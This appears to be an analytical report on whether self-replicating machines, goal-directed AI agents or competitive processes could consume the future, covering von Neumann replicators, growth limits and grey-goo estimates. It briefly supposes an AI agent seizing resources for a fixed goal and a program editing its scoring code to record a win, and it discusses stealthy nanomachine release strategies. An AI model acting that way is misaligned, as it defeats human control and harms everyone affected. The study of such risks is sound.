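# Could self-replicating or goal-directed processes fill the future with outcomes humans would not want?

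## The question and the terms it needs

A self-replicating machine is one that builds working copies of itself from the materials around it. Suppose one does nothing else. It digs up metal, makes a second machine and starts again, and the second machine does the same. The number of machines doubles each round, so after thirty rounds there are about a billion. The machines are no use to anyone, but as long as the metal lasts and nothing interferes, they keep turning more of it into machines.

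Some philosophers and AI researchers worry that self-replicating or goal-directed processes could destroy most of the future's potential value. In the "grey goo" scenario, microscopic machines consume the biosphere. In others, space probes copy themselves from star to star, or a powerful AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. In a slower version, which involves no rogue machine, competition between people, companies or programs gradually removes whatever doesn't help anyone compete. These scenarios have similar outcomes but different mechanisms, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to another.

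### Replicators, optimising processes and agents

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" to evolutionary theory in 1976 as a more general term than "gene". He later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001), a definition broad enough to include a sheet of paper on an office photocopier. Dawkins also distinguished active replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied, from inactive ones. Only active replicators matter to this report's question, so here a replicator means anything that causes copies of itself to be made, accurately enough that the copies can produce copies in turn.

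A replicator can cause copies of itself to be made while relying on outside help, as genes do when they replicate using elaborate molecular machinery. Some critics took Dawkins to imply that a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start replicating by itself, which no biologist believes. Any artificial replicator will also have its own requirements.

An optimising process reliably pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not it represents them. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak example, because it still ends up at the bottom if nudged. *introduction to optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts such cases as optimisation and treats agents as one type of optimiser. The post also raises the problem that an observer can declare whatever path a system happened to follow to be its target. The term is only meaningful if the observer names the outcome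 beforehand and the process still reaches it after a disturbance.

"Goal-directed agent" is a more demanding term. It means an optimising process that represents an outcome and chooses actions because it expects them to bring that outcome about. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

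The main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the odds on the cheese are swapped and the mouse learns of the change, it should start choosing left, whereas an object that merely slid to the right would keep sliding right.

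An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives deliberately odd examples of final goals that an artificial mind might have, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating digits of pi forever. Neither goal includes making copies of the agent. A sand-counter might copy itself to finish sooner, but it would have no reason to continue once extra copies stopped helping.

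The remaining terms describe populations. Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies in a given environment. Selection is the change in a population that follows when some heritable traits lead to more copies than others. Richard Lewontin's classic statement, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, has three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness passes from parents to offspring. Even a small difference in fitness can make a rare type common. If type A leaves 1.01 copies for every copy that type B leaves, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.01ⁿ over n generations. If there is one A per million Bs at the start, the two types are equally common after about 1,390 generations.

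This arithmetic assumes that the advantage stays constant, and often it doesn't. When each type does better while it is rare, the population can settle at a stable mixture and stop changing, although selection is still at work. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Samir Okasha concludes that theory gives no general guarantee that natural selection maximises fitness. Anyone who predicts that competition will drive a population in a particular direction has to show it for that population.

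### Three kinds of process

Many replicators have no goals. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, imagine moving a human gene to a random spot in the nucleus of its cell. It would generally leave no copies there, because a cell replicates DNA only from a special starting sequence. They conclude that a gene alone is not even a candidate for having a goal, because it cannot maintain or reproduce itself outside its place in a larger system. Yet genes have spread copies of themselves over most of the planet, and the metal-digging machine could also spread without having a goal.

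An agent with a fixed goal poses a different danger from a mindless replicator. There may be only one such agent, and it may never make another. If its goal is to count grains of sand, for example, it might take over a continent because doing so helps it count. It can also plan around obstacles that would stop a replicator.

In some populations, competition also produces a direction that no member intends. The essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes an economy that automates itself until humans have no place in it. The ending is the same whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first, because in both versions companies that are slow to automate fall behind. Persuading or shutting down a single company would not change the ending either.

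The essay avoids describing such a process as an agent with a plan of its own, on the grounds that this would cause more confusion than it is worth. Okasha is similarly wary of treating natural selection as an agent, though much more comfortable treating organisms that way. There is a practical reason to share this caution. People can try to change an agent's goal or switch the agent off, but since competition has no goal to change, they would have to alter the conditions under which it takes place.

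### Where some familiar things belong

A thermostat optimises but does not copy itself. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. In their example, someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, so it isn't an agent by their test. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

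*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. *Discovering Agents* sets a stricter test, which a program passes if it searches ahead, using the rules to predict where each move leads, because it would play differently under different rules. A program that learned its habits in training and can no longer learn would not adapt this way, so the training process is a better candidate for the agent. The searching program is an agent by the definition above, but it is harmless because it acts only on a board.

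Bacteria are harder to classify. They copy themselves (strictly, on Dawkins's view, the replicator is the bacterium's whole genome), and they evolve by selection. They also measure how the concentration of a nutrient changes from one point to the next and move towards where it is higher, which *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* describes as a primordial form of decision-making. In *Mind Everywhere*, an agent is any system that can promote its goals, and cells are explicitly included. Bourrat and Barron accept free-living cells as candidates for goal-directedness because they can survive and reproduce when moved around their normal environment, but they consider it debatable whether a bacterium represents its surroundings.

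A firm resembles a textbook agent in that it sets a price to maximise profit and would set a different one if its customers became more sensitive to price. But Okasha thinks that a group counts as an agent only when it has "unity of purpose", as an ant colony might, and the private interests of managers and staff often undermine that unity in a firm. Firms also belong to markets, which can move in directions that no firm chose. For many questions about the long-term future, the market may be more important to study than the firm.

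The self-copying probe is a replicator by design, but it could also belong to the other two kinds. If its software plans ahead, it is an agent. If its descendants inherit copying errors that affect how fast they copy themselves, they are a population under selection, and they may eventually lose the goal that the builders gave the original probe.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any test could settle the hard cases. A mouse's behaviour in a maze, for example, is consistent with wanting this piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or just wanting to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. This hardly matters for much of the present question, because a bacterium covers the same amount of pond whether or not it really has goals. It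 matters more for predicting behaviour. A chess program that aims to win and one that aims to have the scoring code record a win will make the same moves until they can edit the code.

### "Fill the future" and "not want"

A process fills the future if it takes most of the resources that anyone could use. The claim may be about the Earth alone or about the affectable universe, which is the part of the universe that something leaving Earth could still reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of space. A process might be able to fill the Earth but not the affectable universe.

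"Most" is also compatible with human survival. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways of losing a competition. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may live on indefinitely, perhaps with no drop in numbers, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom considers even the second a disaster, because the winners consume "like a ravaging fire" space, sunlight and matter that others could have used better. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive in comfort might reasonably consider the second outcome less bad.

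"Outcomes humans would not want" is vaguer still, and has at least three readings.

- People as they are now would reject the outcome. This is the easiest reading to satisfy, since people reject a great deal that is merely strange to them.
- People would still reject it after reflection, with better information and time to think. Bostrom appeals to this standard in asking whether we would "upon reflection" favour a world in which alien kinds of complex system had replaced human minds.
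- The outcome has no value from any point of view. Bostrom describes an advanced society, full of intricate and intelligent structures, that contains no being whose welfare matters. It may be enormously rich, but there is nobody there to benefit.

The same future can be good on one reading and bad on another. A galaxy of contented minds very unlike ours might repel most people today, but many of them might approve of it after a century of thought, and it might be clearly good for the minds living in it. A galaxy of conscious workers doing endless drudgery could fail the reflective standard while still containing beings with a point of view. Bostrom's empty society is the bleakest case, and it also depends most on a theory of which systems are conscious. Bostrom thinks the loss would depend on whether the machines that replaced biological humans were conscious and had a welfare of their own,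 not on the replacement itself.

### The argument in four premises

The case for concern can now take a fairly exact form.

1. A process of one of these kinds can arise.
2. It can outgrow whatever would check it.
3. What it produces is not what humans would want.
4. Nothing stops or reverses it in time.

If all four premises hold, such a process fills the future with things humans would not want. Premise 2 concerns the limits that exist whether or not anyone responds to the process. Every population of organisms, even slow-breeding ones like elephants, would keep growing if nothing limited it, but food, nesting sites, predators, disease and climate limit its growth. Premise 4 concerns how people, or whoever else is around, respond.

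The argument needs all four premises. It fails if the process that spreads makes something wonderful, or if people shut down a horrible one in its first week. The conclusion is therefore less likely than any one of the stories may make it seem. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a chance of about 66%. At 50% each, that falls to about 6%. These figures are illustrative, and the premises are not independent, since a process that has escaped every natural check will probably also be harder to stop on purpose.

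The argument needs all four premises to hold for any single process, but there are several candidate processes, so a sceptic has to find a weak premise for each, and it probably won't be the same one every time. Mindless replicators certainly exist, and the question is whether any of them could escape the limits that have always held bacteria back. For fixed-goal agents, much of the dispute is about whether anyone would build a powerful one. Competition is already under way in markets and natural selection, so the dispute there is mostly about whether the results would be bad and whether the competitors could agree to change course.

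## What a self-copying system needs and what limits it

### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build another machine like itself. The obvious methods have problems. A machine that copied itself by inspection would have to examine its own parts while they were moving, and might have to take itself apart. If it worked from a blueprint instead, the blueprint would have to show everything in the finished machine, including the blueprint itself, so it would contain a picture of itself, which would contain a smaller picture, and so on without end.

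In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann avoided the regress with four parts. A constructor builds whatever machine a description specifies, using components from its surroundings. The description is a string of symbols, like a long punched tape. A copier duplicates any such string, and a controller runs the other parts in order. The description covers the constructor, copier and controller, but not itself.

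1. The controller gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller gives the same description to the copier, which makes a duplicate.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

The new machine now has everything the old one had, so it can copy itself too. The design works because it uses the description in two ways. As the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain, the constructor interprets the symbols as commands, while the copier reproduces only their sequence. The copier doesn't need a description of what it copies, so the description does not have to describe itself.

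Living cells divide the work in a similar way. Some molecules read genes to build proteins, and others duplicate the DNA. Von Neumann arrived at this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner said von Neumann was right where the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had been wrong. Chromosomes hold only the plan, but Schrödinger had thought they were also the builder.

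The description can also include a part that plays no role in copying, such as a solar panel or a paperclip press, and the constructor will build that too. If there is an error in the description of the paperclip press, the offspring can still reproduce and will pass the error on. An error in the description of the constructor usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Such machines could therefore evolve, but mostly in the parts that don't do the copying.

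The first full implementation, in 1995, ran on a simulated grid of cells. The machine's body took up 6,329 cells and its description another 145,315, and it needed about 63 billion time steps to make one copy. The simulation also provided much of what the machine needed, including empty space to build in and cells that never wore out. A physical machine would have to find or make the equivalents.

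### Closure

A self-copying system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. NASA's 1980 study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, which sketched a self-growing factory on the Moon, treated closure as a central problem. The plan was to land a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Robots would melt lunar soil into a hard floor with focused sunlight, dig up more soil, refine it chemically and cast most of the parts from basalt or metal. Solar cells would provide the power. In about a year, the factory would produce new equipment equal to its own mass.

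The study broke closure down into three questions: whether the factory can make every kind of part it contains, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. Microchips were the hardest case, and the designers thought it might be more practical to ship them from Earth. They compared such parts to vitamins, which an animal needs in small amounts but cannot make.

A small gap in closure has a large effect on growth. Suppose the factory can make 95% of its mass, so each new 100-tonne factory needs 5 tonnes from Earth. Ten doublings add 1,023 factories and require about 5,100 tonnes of imports. The next ten doublings require more than 5 million tonnes. If rockets can deliver only 50 tonnes a year, the Moon gains ten factories a year, however many it already has. Growth is then linear, and whoever controls the rockets can stop it.

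Closure also depends on the surroundings. A bacterium in broth needs little added because the broth contains sugar and amino acids, but the same bacterium would starve on bare rock.

Modern industry, taken as a whole, comes fairly close to closure, but people are among its working parts. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, asked how fast it could grow if AI and robots replaced them. They expected three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robot factories build more robot factories and double in number about once a year, even with today's physical technology. Eventually, very small machines might double in days or weeks. Davidson also discussed the case for weekly doubling, and the limits that natural resources would set, with the philosopher Will MacAskill in the podcast *When will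 AI transform the physical world?*

The yearly figure is easier to defend because it assumes existing production methods. The faster figure relies on trends in manufacturing costs and a comparison with organisms. Bacteria can double in under an hour, so physics allows a complicated object to copy itself quickly. But bacteria build themselves from a few common elements in warm water, and no one has shown that machines able to do the work of a steel mill could build themselves that way.

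Present growth is slower. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely between types of robot. New factories take time to build, but most components would not hold production back. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a kind of gearbox, which limits humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond. A thirtyfold increase is about five doublings, so an industry that doubled yearly would reach the current limit in about five years and could then grow only as fast as the supply of gearboxes.

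### Doubling, and why it slows down

The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. A one-kilogram replicator and its copies would roughly match that after 82 doublings, since 2⁸² is about 4.8 × 10²⁴. That would take about nineteen months at one doubling a week, or 82 years at one a year.

The starting mass has little effect on the number of doublings needed. A 100-tonne lunar seed is 100,000 times heavier than the one-kilogram machine but needs only about 17 fewer doublings. Most of the damage comes in the last few doublings. Ten doublings before the end, the replicators make up only about a thousandth of the planet. Anyone who waited until then to respond would have ten years left if the doubling time were a year, or ten hours if it were an hour.

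No real replicator could follow this curve to the end. The curve assumes that each machine keeps copying itself at the same rate no matter how many others exist, and several things prevent that.

Materials are one limit on self-copying machines, which stop copying when any necessary ingredient runs out. Suppose copper makes up 1% of each machine and one part in 20,000 of the rock the machines dig. Then they can turn at most one two-hundredth of the rock into copies of themselves. This stops them fewer than eight doublings short of using all the rock, and converting even one two-hundredth of a planet's crust would leave the planet in ruins.

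Energy would run short sooner. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth intercepts about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use doubled each time the number of factories did, it would equal all of that sunlight after about thirteen doublings.

Fuels and nuclear reactors could supply more energy, but practically all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which they would have to get rid of. After six doublings of today's energy use, the heat from such sources would equal about 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. After thirteen, it would exceed all of the absorbed sunlight, and the surface would be more than 50°C hotter, according to a simple radiation balance. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that light anyway, but the available sunlight limits their output. Robert Freitas's analysis of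 grey goo uses the same constraint on heat.

Transport limits how fast a self-copying system can grow, even when resources are plentiful. When a colony spreads outwards, only the machines at its edge can reach fresh material. If the edge advances at a steady speed, a flat colony grows with the square of time and a solid ball with the cube, both of which are far slower than exponential growth in the long run. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) observed this slowdown in self-copying programs. When any program could meet any other, the replicators took over at least half of a population of n programs in about log n steps. When programs could meet only their neighbours on a square grid, the time was proportional to √n. For 131,072 programs, the logarithm (to base 2) is 17 and the square root is about 362.

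A single machine also has trouble growing. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, examined a design for a molecular assembler, a microscopic machine that would build things molecule by molecule. If every dimension doubles, the volume rises eightfold but the surface only fourfold, so each patch of surface must let in twice as much material and power to keep the same copying time. They suggested folding the surface, as the gut does. This limit applies to one design, and a different design could avoid it.

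Physical limits guarantee that exponential growth ends, but they protect people only if they take effect before everything worth protecting is gone. For the machines in these examples, the energy and heat limits take effect dozens of doublings before the planet's mass becomes a limit, but even that might be too late for anyone living nearby.

### The error threshold

Copying errors set another kind of limit. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that if copying is too inaccurate, selection cannot preserve a replicator's instructions, however good they are. Suppose the instructions are L symbols long, each symbol has a chance u of being miscopied, and the original type makes s copies for every copy that a mutant makes.

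1. The chance of copying one symbol correctly is 1 − u. The chance of copying all L correctly is (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small.
2. The original makes s copies for each copy a mutant makes, but only a fraction e^(−uL) of them are faithful.
3. The original keeps its place only if its faithful copies outnumber the mutant's copies, which means s × e^(−uL) > 1.
4. Taking logarithms gives uL < ln(s), or L < ln(s)/u.

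If the advantage s is 2 and the error rate u is one in a billion, selection can preserve about 700 million symbols, since the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693. If u is one in a thousand, the limit is only about 700. Increasing the advantage helps much less than improving accuracy. Raising s from 2 to 1,000 increases the limit about tenfold, and so does cutting the error rate tenfold.

The formula simplifies by assuming that all mutants are equally bad, that none of them mutates back, and that every type grows exponentially. The last assumption may be wrong for the earliest life, because a new strand of RNA tends to stick to the strand it was copied from, which slows copying as the molecules become common. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* modelled such populations. When the populations were large and the types copied at similar rates, most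 types coexisted, and the error threshold was less severe than under exponential growth.

An engineer can get round the threshold more directly by storing the machine's description three times and taking a majority vote on each symbol. An error then gets through only when at least two of the three copies are wrong. With u at one in a billion, the chance of that is at most about 3 in 10¹⁸ per symbol, and the same formula allows more than 10¹⁷ symbols. The threshold was probably a serious obstacle for early chemistry, but it is a weak one for a machine with digital instructions. Hardware errors may be harder to manage. Freitas and Merkle's assembler has no means of repair and is meant to be discarded after a single fault, which works only if it is small enough for radiation damage to be rare.

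A population can stay within the threshold and still change. At the limit in the first example, half of all copies contain at least one error. Selection maintains the original type, but errors keep producing mutants, and some of them may copy faster.

The formula also reveals a problem for building a safe replicator. Suppose the description includes an instruction to stop at the edge of the desert. Until the machines reach the edge, those that have lost the instruction copy just as fast as those that still have it. For that part of the description, s = 1, and since ln(1) = 0, only accurate copying protects the instruction, not selection. At the edge, selection favors the machines that have lost the instruction, because they keep going while the others stop. Copying accuracy therefore matters a great deal for space probes that would have to keep their builders' instructions over many generations.

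### Does copying favour simplicity?

If selection preserves only what helps copying, a replicator might be expected to lose everything else. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) found this in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After twenty minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this step many times. They gradually cut the waiting time to five minutes, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first.

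The RNA stopped producing infectious virus between the fourth and fifth transfers. By the 74th transfer it had lost 83% of its length and produced new molecules fifteen times as fast as the original. Its shorter length accounted for a factor of about six, and faster synthesis for another 2.6. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of its genes but kept the site that the copying enzyme recognises. It is about as close as anyone has come in a laboratory to making a pure replicator, one whose every trait serves further copying.

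But the experimenters supplied the enzyme. One of the genes that the RNA lost coded for part of that same enzyme, and the RNA didn't need it in the test tube. In terms of closure, the RNA could become simple because its surroundings provided nearly everything required to copy it. The same system could also gain abilities when conditions changed. When the researchers added a little ethidium bromide, which interferes with RNA copying, the RNA picked up three mutations within 25 rounds and became more resistant.

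Later experiments gave the RNA less outside help. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) started with a single type of RNA that carries the gene for its own copying enzyme. The researchers still supplied the machinery that turns genes into proteins. They kept the RNA in tiny water droplets in oil, let it copy for five hours, diluted it fivefold with fresh droplets and stirred, then repeated the process for a total of 240 rounds.

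Some molecules again lost the enzyme gene. These parasites were about 500 letters long, compared with about 2,000 for the hosts, and could copy themselves only with a host's enzyme. This time the parasites did not take over. A population of only parasites would have no enzyme, and the droplets probably helped by keeping parasites away from some hosts. The single ancestor gave rise to three lineages of hosts and two of parasites. Their numbers fluctuated widely at first and stabilized in roughly the last fifty rounds.

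By then one host's enzyme was copying all five lineages. When Mizuuchi and colleagues simulated the network without one of its members, others tended to die out, and a test-tube experiment confirmed one of these cases. Two more runs, branched from the main one about a third of the way through, also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites, but with different mutations.

Parasites may even have made the network easier to sustain. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* reports simulations in which a host and a parasite could persist together under a wider range of conditions than two hosts could.

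In the 2022 experiment, the network became more complex, but the individual molecules did not grow longer. But Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, found that two cooperating RNAs could join into one longer molecule, even though longer molecules take more time to copy. Theorists had predicted this for replicators in compartments. Linkage keeps the partners together when a droplet divides, while unlinked partners can end up in different halves.

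Computer programs can also shrink or become more complex as they evolve. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program 80 instructions long and let it multiply, with mutations, in a virtual computer he named Tierra. The program's descendants competed for memory and processor time and diversified into parasites and symbiotic partners, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts. One type of parasite, only 45 instructions long, had lost the code for copying itself and ran its neighbours' copying code instead.

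Ray wrote the first replicator himself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether one could arise without a designer. They filled a simulated pool with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, written in a tiny programming language that lets programs overwrite themselves and each other. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split them again. Nothing rewarded copying, but self-copying programs took over the pool in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often without random mutation, and the researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because the programs modified themselves and one another.

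The team's follow-up has revised that conclusion. In 2024 they could detect replicators only once these had spread through the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that can recognise a single replicator. On average, the soup went through about 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared. Finding one among purely random programs took 29 million, but it took only 450,000 when the random programs had an even mix of working instructions and inert bytes. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, though a replicator needs it to spread.

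These results make the first step look easy, at least in a friendly environment. In one of the languages that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried, a single byte can copy itself, because the language already has an instruction for copying. In another, SUBLEQ, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and in a variant of SUBLEQ it was 25. No replicator arose in either, even after billions of program runs, but when the researchers inserted one by hand, it often took over quickly. The more a replicator has to do for itself, the less likely it is to arise by chance. A machine that had to mine its own metal would be extremely unlikely to arise that way, so if one ever exists, someone will almost certainly have built it or its ancestor.

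*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether replicators crowd out everything else. The experiment gave random 32-byte programs polynomials to evaluate. A program that evaluated its polynomial correctly got more chances to interact with others, but it still had to copy itself to spread. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic. As they spread, they displaced programs that could evaluate their polynomials, and the number of solved tasks fell.

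Then a second kind of replicator took over. It used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory at once, so it needed only a few bytes to copy itself and had the rest free. The number of solved tasks recovered and kept growing. The compact replicators took over even without a reward for arithmetic, because mutations were less likely to break them, but they did so much sooner with the reward. In a comparison where the system copied the programs, leaving them all their space for arithmetic, the programs solved more of the harder tasks.

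These experiments suggest that copying has no general tendency towards simplicity or complexity. Replicators lose functions that their surroundings already provide, and they keep or gain whatever helps them get copied, which may include defences against parasites or an ability to work with partners. A rich, uniform environment that rewards only speed is the most likely to produce something like Spiegelman's RNA. A crowded one may produce an intricate ecosystem, though not necessarily one that is better for people. The programs in the last experiment kept doing arithmetic because Cicala and colleagues had set up a reward for it. Anyone who wanted a population of evolving replicators to keep doing something useful would also have to reward it, for as long as the replicators went on copying.

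## Machines that could consume the biosphere

### Drexler's scenario

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that machines the size of large molecules could build things atom by atom. Some could also copy themselves, and Drexler warned that if these escaped, artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" that eat almost anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

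People who followed nanotechnology called this the grey goo problem, although the machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler explained the name as emphasizing that replicators able to wipe out life might be duller than a single species of crabgrass. They could spread better than living things and still have no value.

The scenario makes the strong assumption that the machines can operate without a factory, power line or operator. It also assumes that they have complete closure in the wild, meaning that they can get all their materials and energy from ordinary matter such as leaves, soil and flesh. A machine that needed even one refined ingredient would stop multiplying soon after it left the laboratory. Finally, the scenario assumes that nothing eats, infects or dismantles the machines fast enough to stop them from spreading.

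### Freitas's limits

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first detailed attempt to quantify the scenario. "Ecophagy" means eating an ecosystem. Freitas expected runaway machines to consume living things more readily than rock. Drexler's designs are mostly carbon and silicon, and carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Living matter also releases energy when burned, while ordinary rock contains very little usable energy.

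The smallest replicator that Freitas thought plausible would have about 70 million atoms and weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Each of its arms would place about a million atoms or small molecules a second, so it might copy itself in 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

Freitas put the mass of the biosphere at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, which is 3 × 10³³ times the mass of this machine. Since 2¹¹⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³³, the machines would need about 110 doublings to match the biosphere's mass. At 100 seconds each, that takes 11,000 seconds, or about three hours, which Freitas rounds to 10,000 seconds. One of his formulas gives 7,600 seconds because it assumes that each new part starts work before the rest of the machine is finished.

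Three hours is a lower bound that accounts only for the speed of the machine's arms. Scarce elements would slow the machines down. The designs that Freitas examined are 4% to 8% sulphur, but the human body, which he uses to represent living matter, is only 0.2% sulphur. A machine that had to gather sulphur from the living matter it consumed might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, which would lengthen three hours to about five days. A different design might use less sulphur, so this limit is weak.

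Dispersal matters more, at least for an accident. Goo that started in one place and drifted at the speed of the wind, about ten metres a second, would need about a month to reach the whole planet. But if an attacker released it at a million evenly spaced sites, the machines would need to travel only about 20 kilometres from one site to the next, which would take 40 minutes.

Energy is a harder limit to overcome. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules of heat. Wood contains about 19 megajoules per kilogram, so the machines would have to burn more than five kilograms of wood to build each kilogram of new machinery, and they might run out of fuel before they ran out of carbon to build with.

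Freitas considered heat an even tighter limit on how fast the machines could consume the biosphere. In his simple model, which leaves out the greenhouse effect, sunlight alone keeps the Earth's surface at 8°C. If the surface warmed to 12°C, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more, so the machines could release heat at that rate without warming it further. He assumed the machines' last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, which is 100 megajoules for every kilogram of the biosphere. At 10¹⁶ watts, releasing that much heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

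This is Freitas's slow case, in which the machines stay just cool enough to escape notice. He thought climate monitoring would immediately detect a warming of about four degrees. He says the whole process would take 20 months, although by his own reckoning the earlier doublings would add about another 20. Hotter or more efficient machines could finish much sooner, according to his figures for the last doubling.

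| Surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

Heat limits the machines' growth only after most of the doublings. If they release 100 megajoules per kilogram and warm the surface to no more than 27°C, the first 95 or so doublings take less than three hours, after which the machines weigh only 0.001% as much as the biosphere. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

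Goo that grew even more slowly to avoid detection would make progress only if it consumed the biosphere faster than plants could replace it. Freitas estimated that plants could replace between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere each year.

He also considered machines that would start with nonliving material. Airborne ones might build themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. Starting from a single machine, they could block the sun in two days. Instruments could detect them at 1% cover, but full cover would follow only three and a half hours later. After that they would shade one another, so their growth would no longer be exponential. Machines made from rock would have to spread across the land to collect sunlight, and would need at least 2.6 years to match the biosphere's mass.

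Freitas expected people to fight back in all these cases. Satellites would look for unusual heat, and defenders would stockpile microscopic robots that could not copy themselves. Against the airborne dust, a million launch sites could each release 88 kilograms of robots, which would drag a net through the entire atmosphere in about a day. He thought defenders would have the advantage while the goo was still multiplying, because they could prepare in advance and because breaking a machine takes less effort than building one. To protect every plant, animal and fungus, he imagined 10²¹ robots that would enter and inspect every cell of these organisms about once a year.

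### Finney and McCluskey's objections

The programmer Hal Finney welcomed the numbers but not the reassurance Freitas drew from them. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) argued that the 20-month case makes sense only if the goo is trying to take over the biosphere without anyone noticing, which he considered absurd. He also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too wasteful. Plants dissipate only about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 might be possible in theory. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven-month case would take about three weeks.

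Finney is right that the results depend heavily on this figure, since the times in the table are proportional to it. But 10 megajoules may not be realistic. Freitas doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than enzymes, which evolution has been refining for billions of years.

The 20-month figure looks too long for another reason, though. It requires the last doubling to release 5 × 10²³ joules, but Freitas estimated that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³. Machines that lived on biomass could release no more than that, and at the same rate they would consume all the biomass in about four months.

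The next day, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Finney described a worse attack. Someone scatters billions of dormant machines over many months, and they all start growing at once, so there is no single hot spot to detect. By the time the planet is noticeably warmer, the goo is only six or seven doublings away from producing enough heat to boil water. At 100 seconds per doubling, that takes about ten minutes.

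The surface would take longer than that to boil, because living matter takes time to heat up. Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of the biosphere and the machines in it implies that warming them from 12°C to 100°C at that power would take well over an hour, and longer if the air absorbed some of the heat. But the same lag would delay the warning, and an extra hour would not save anyone. Finney is still right on the basic point that a heat limit on the goo does not protect people if the heat is lethal too.

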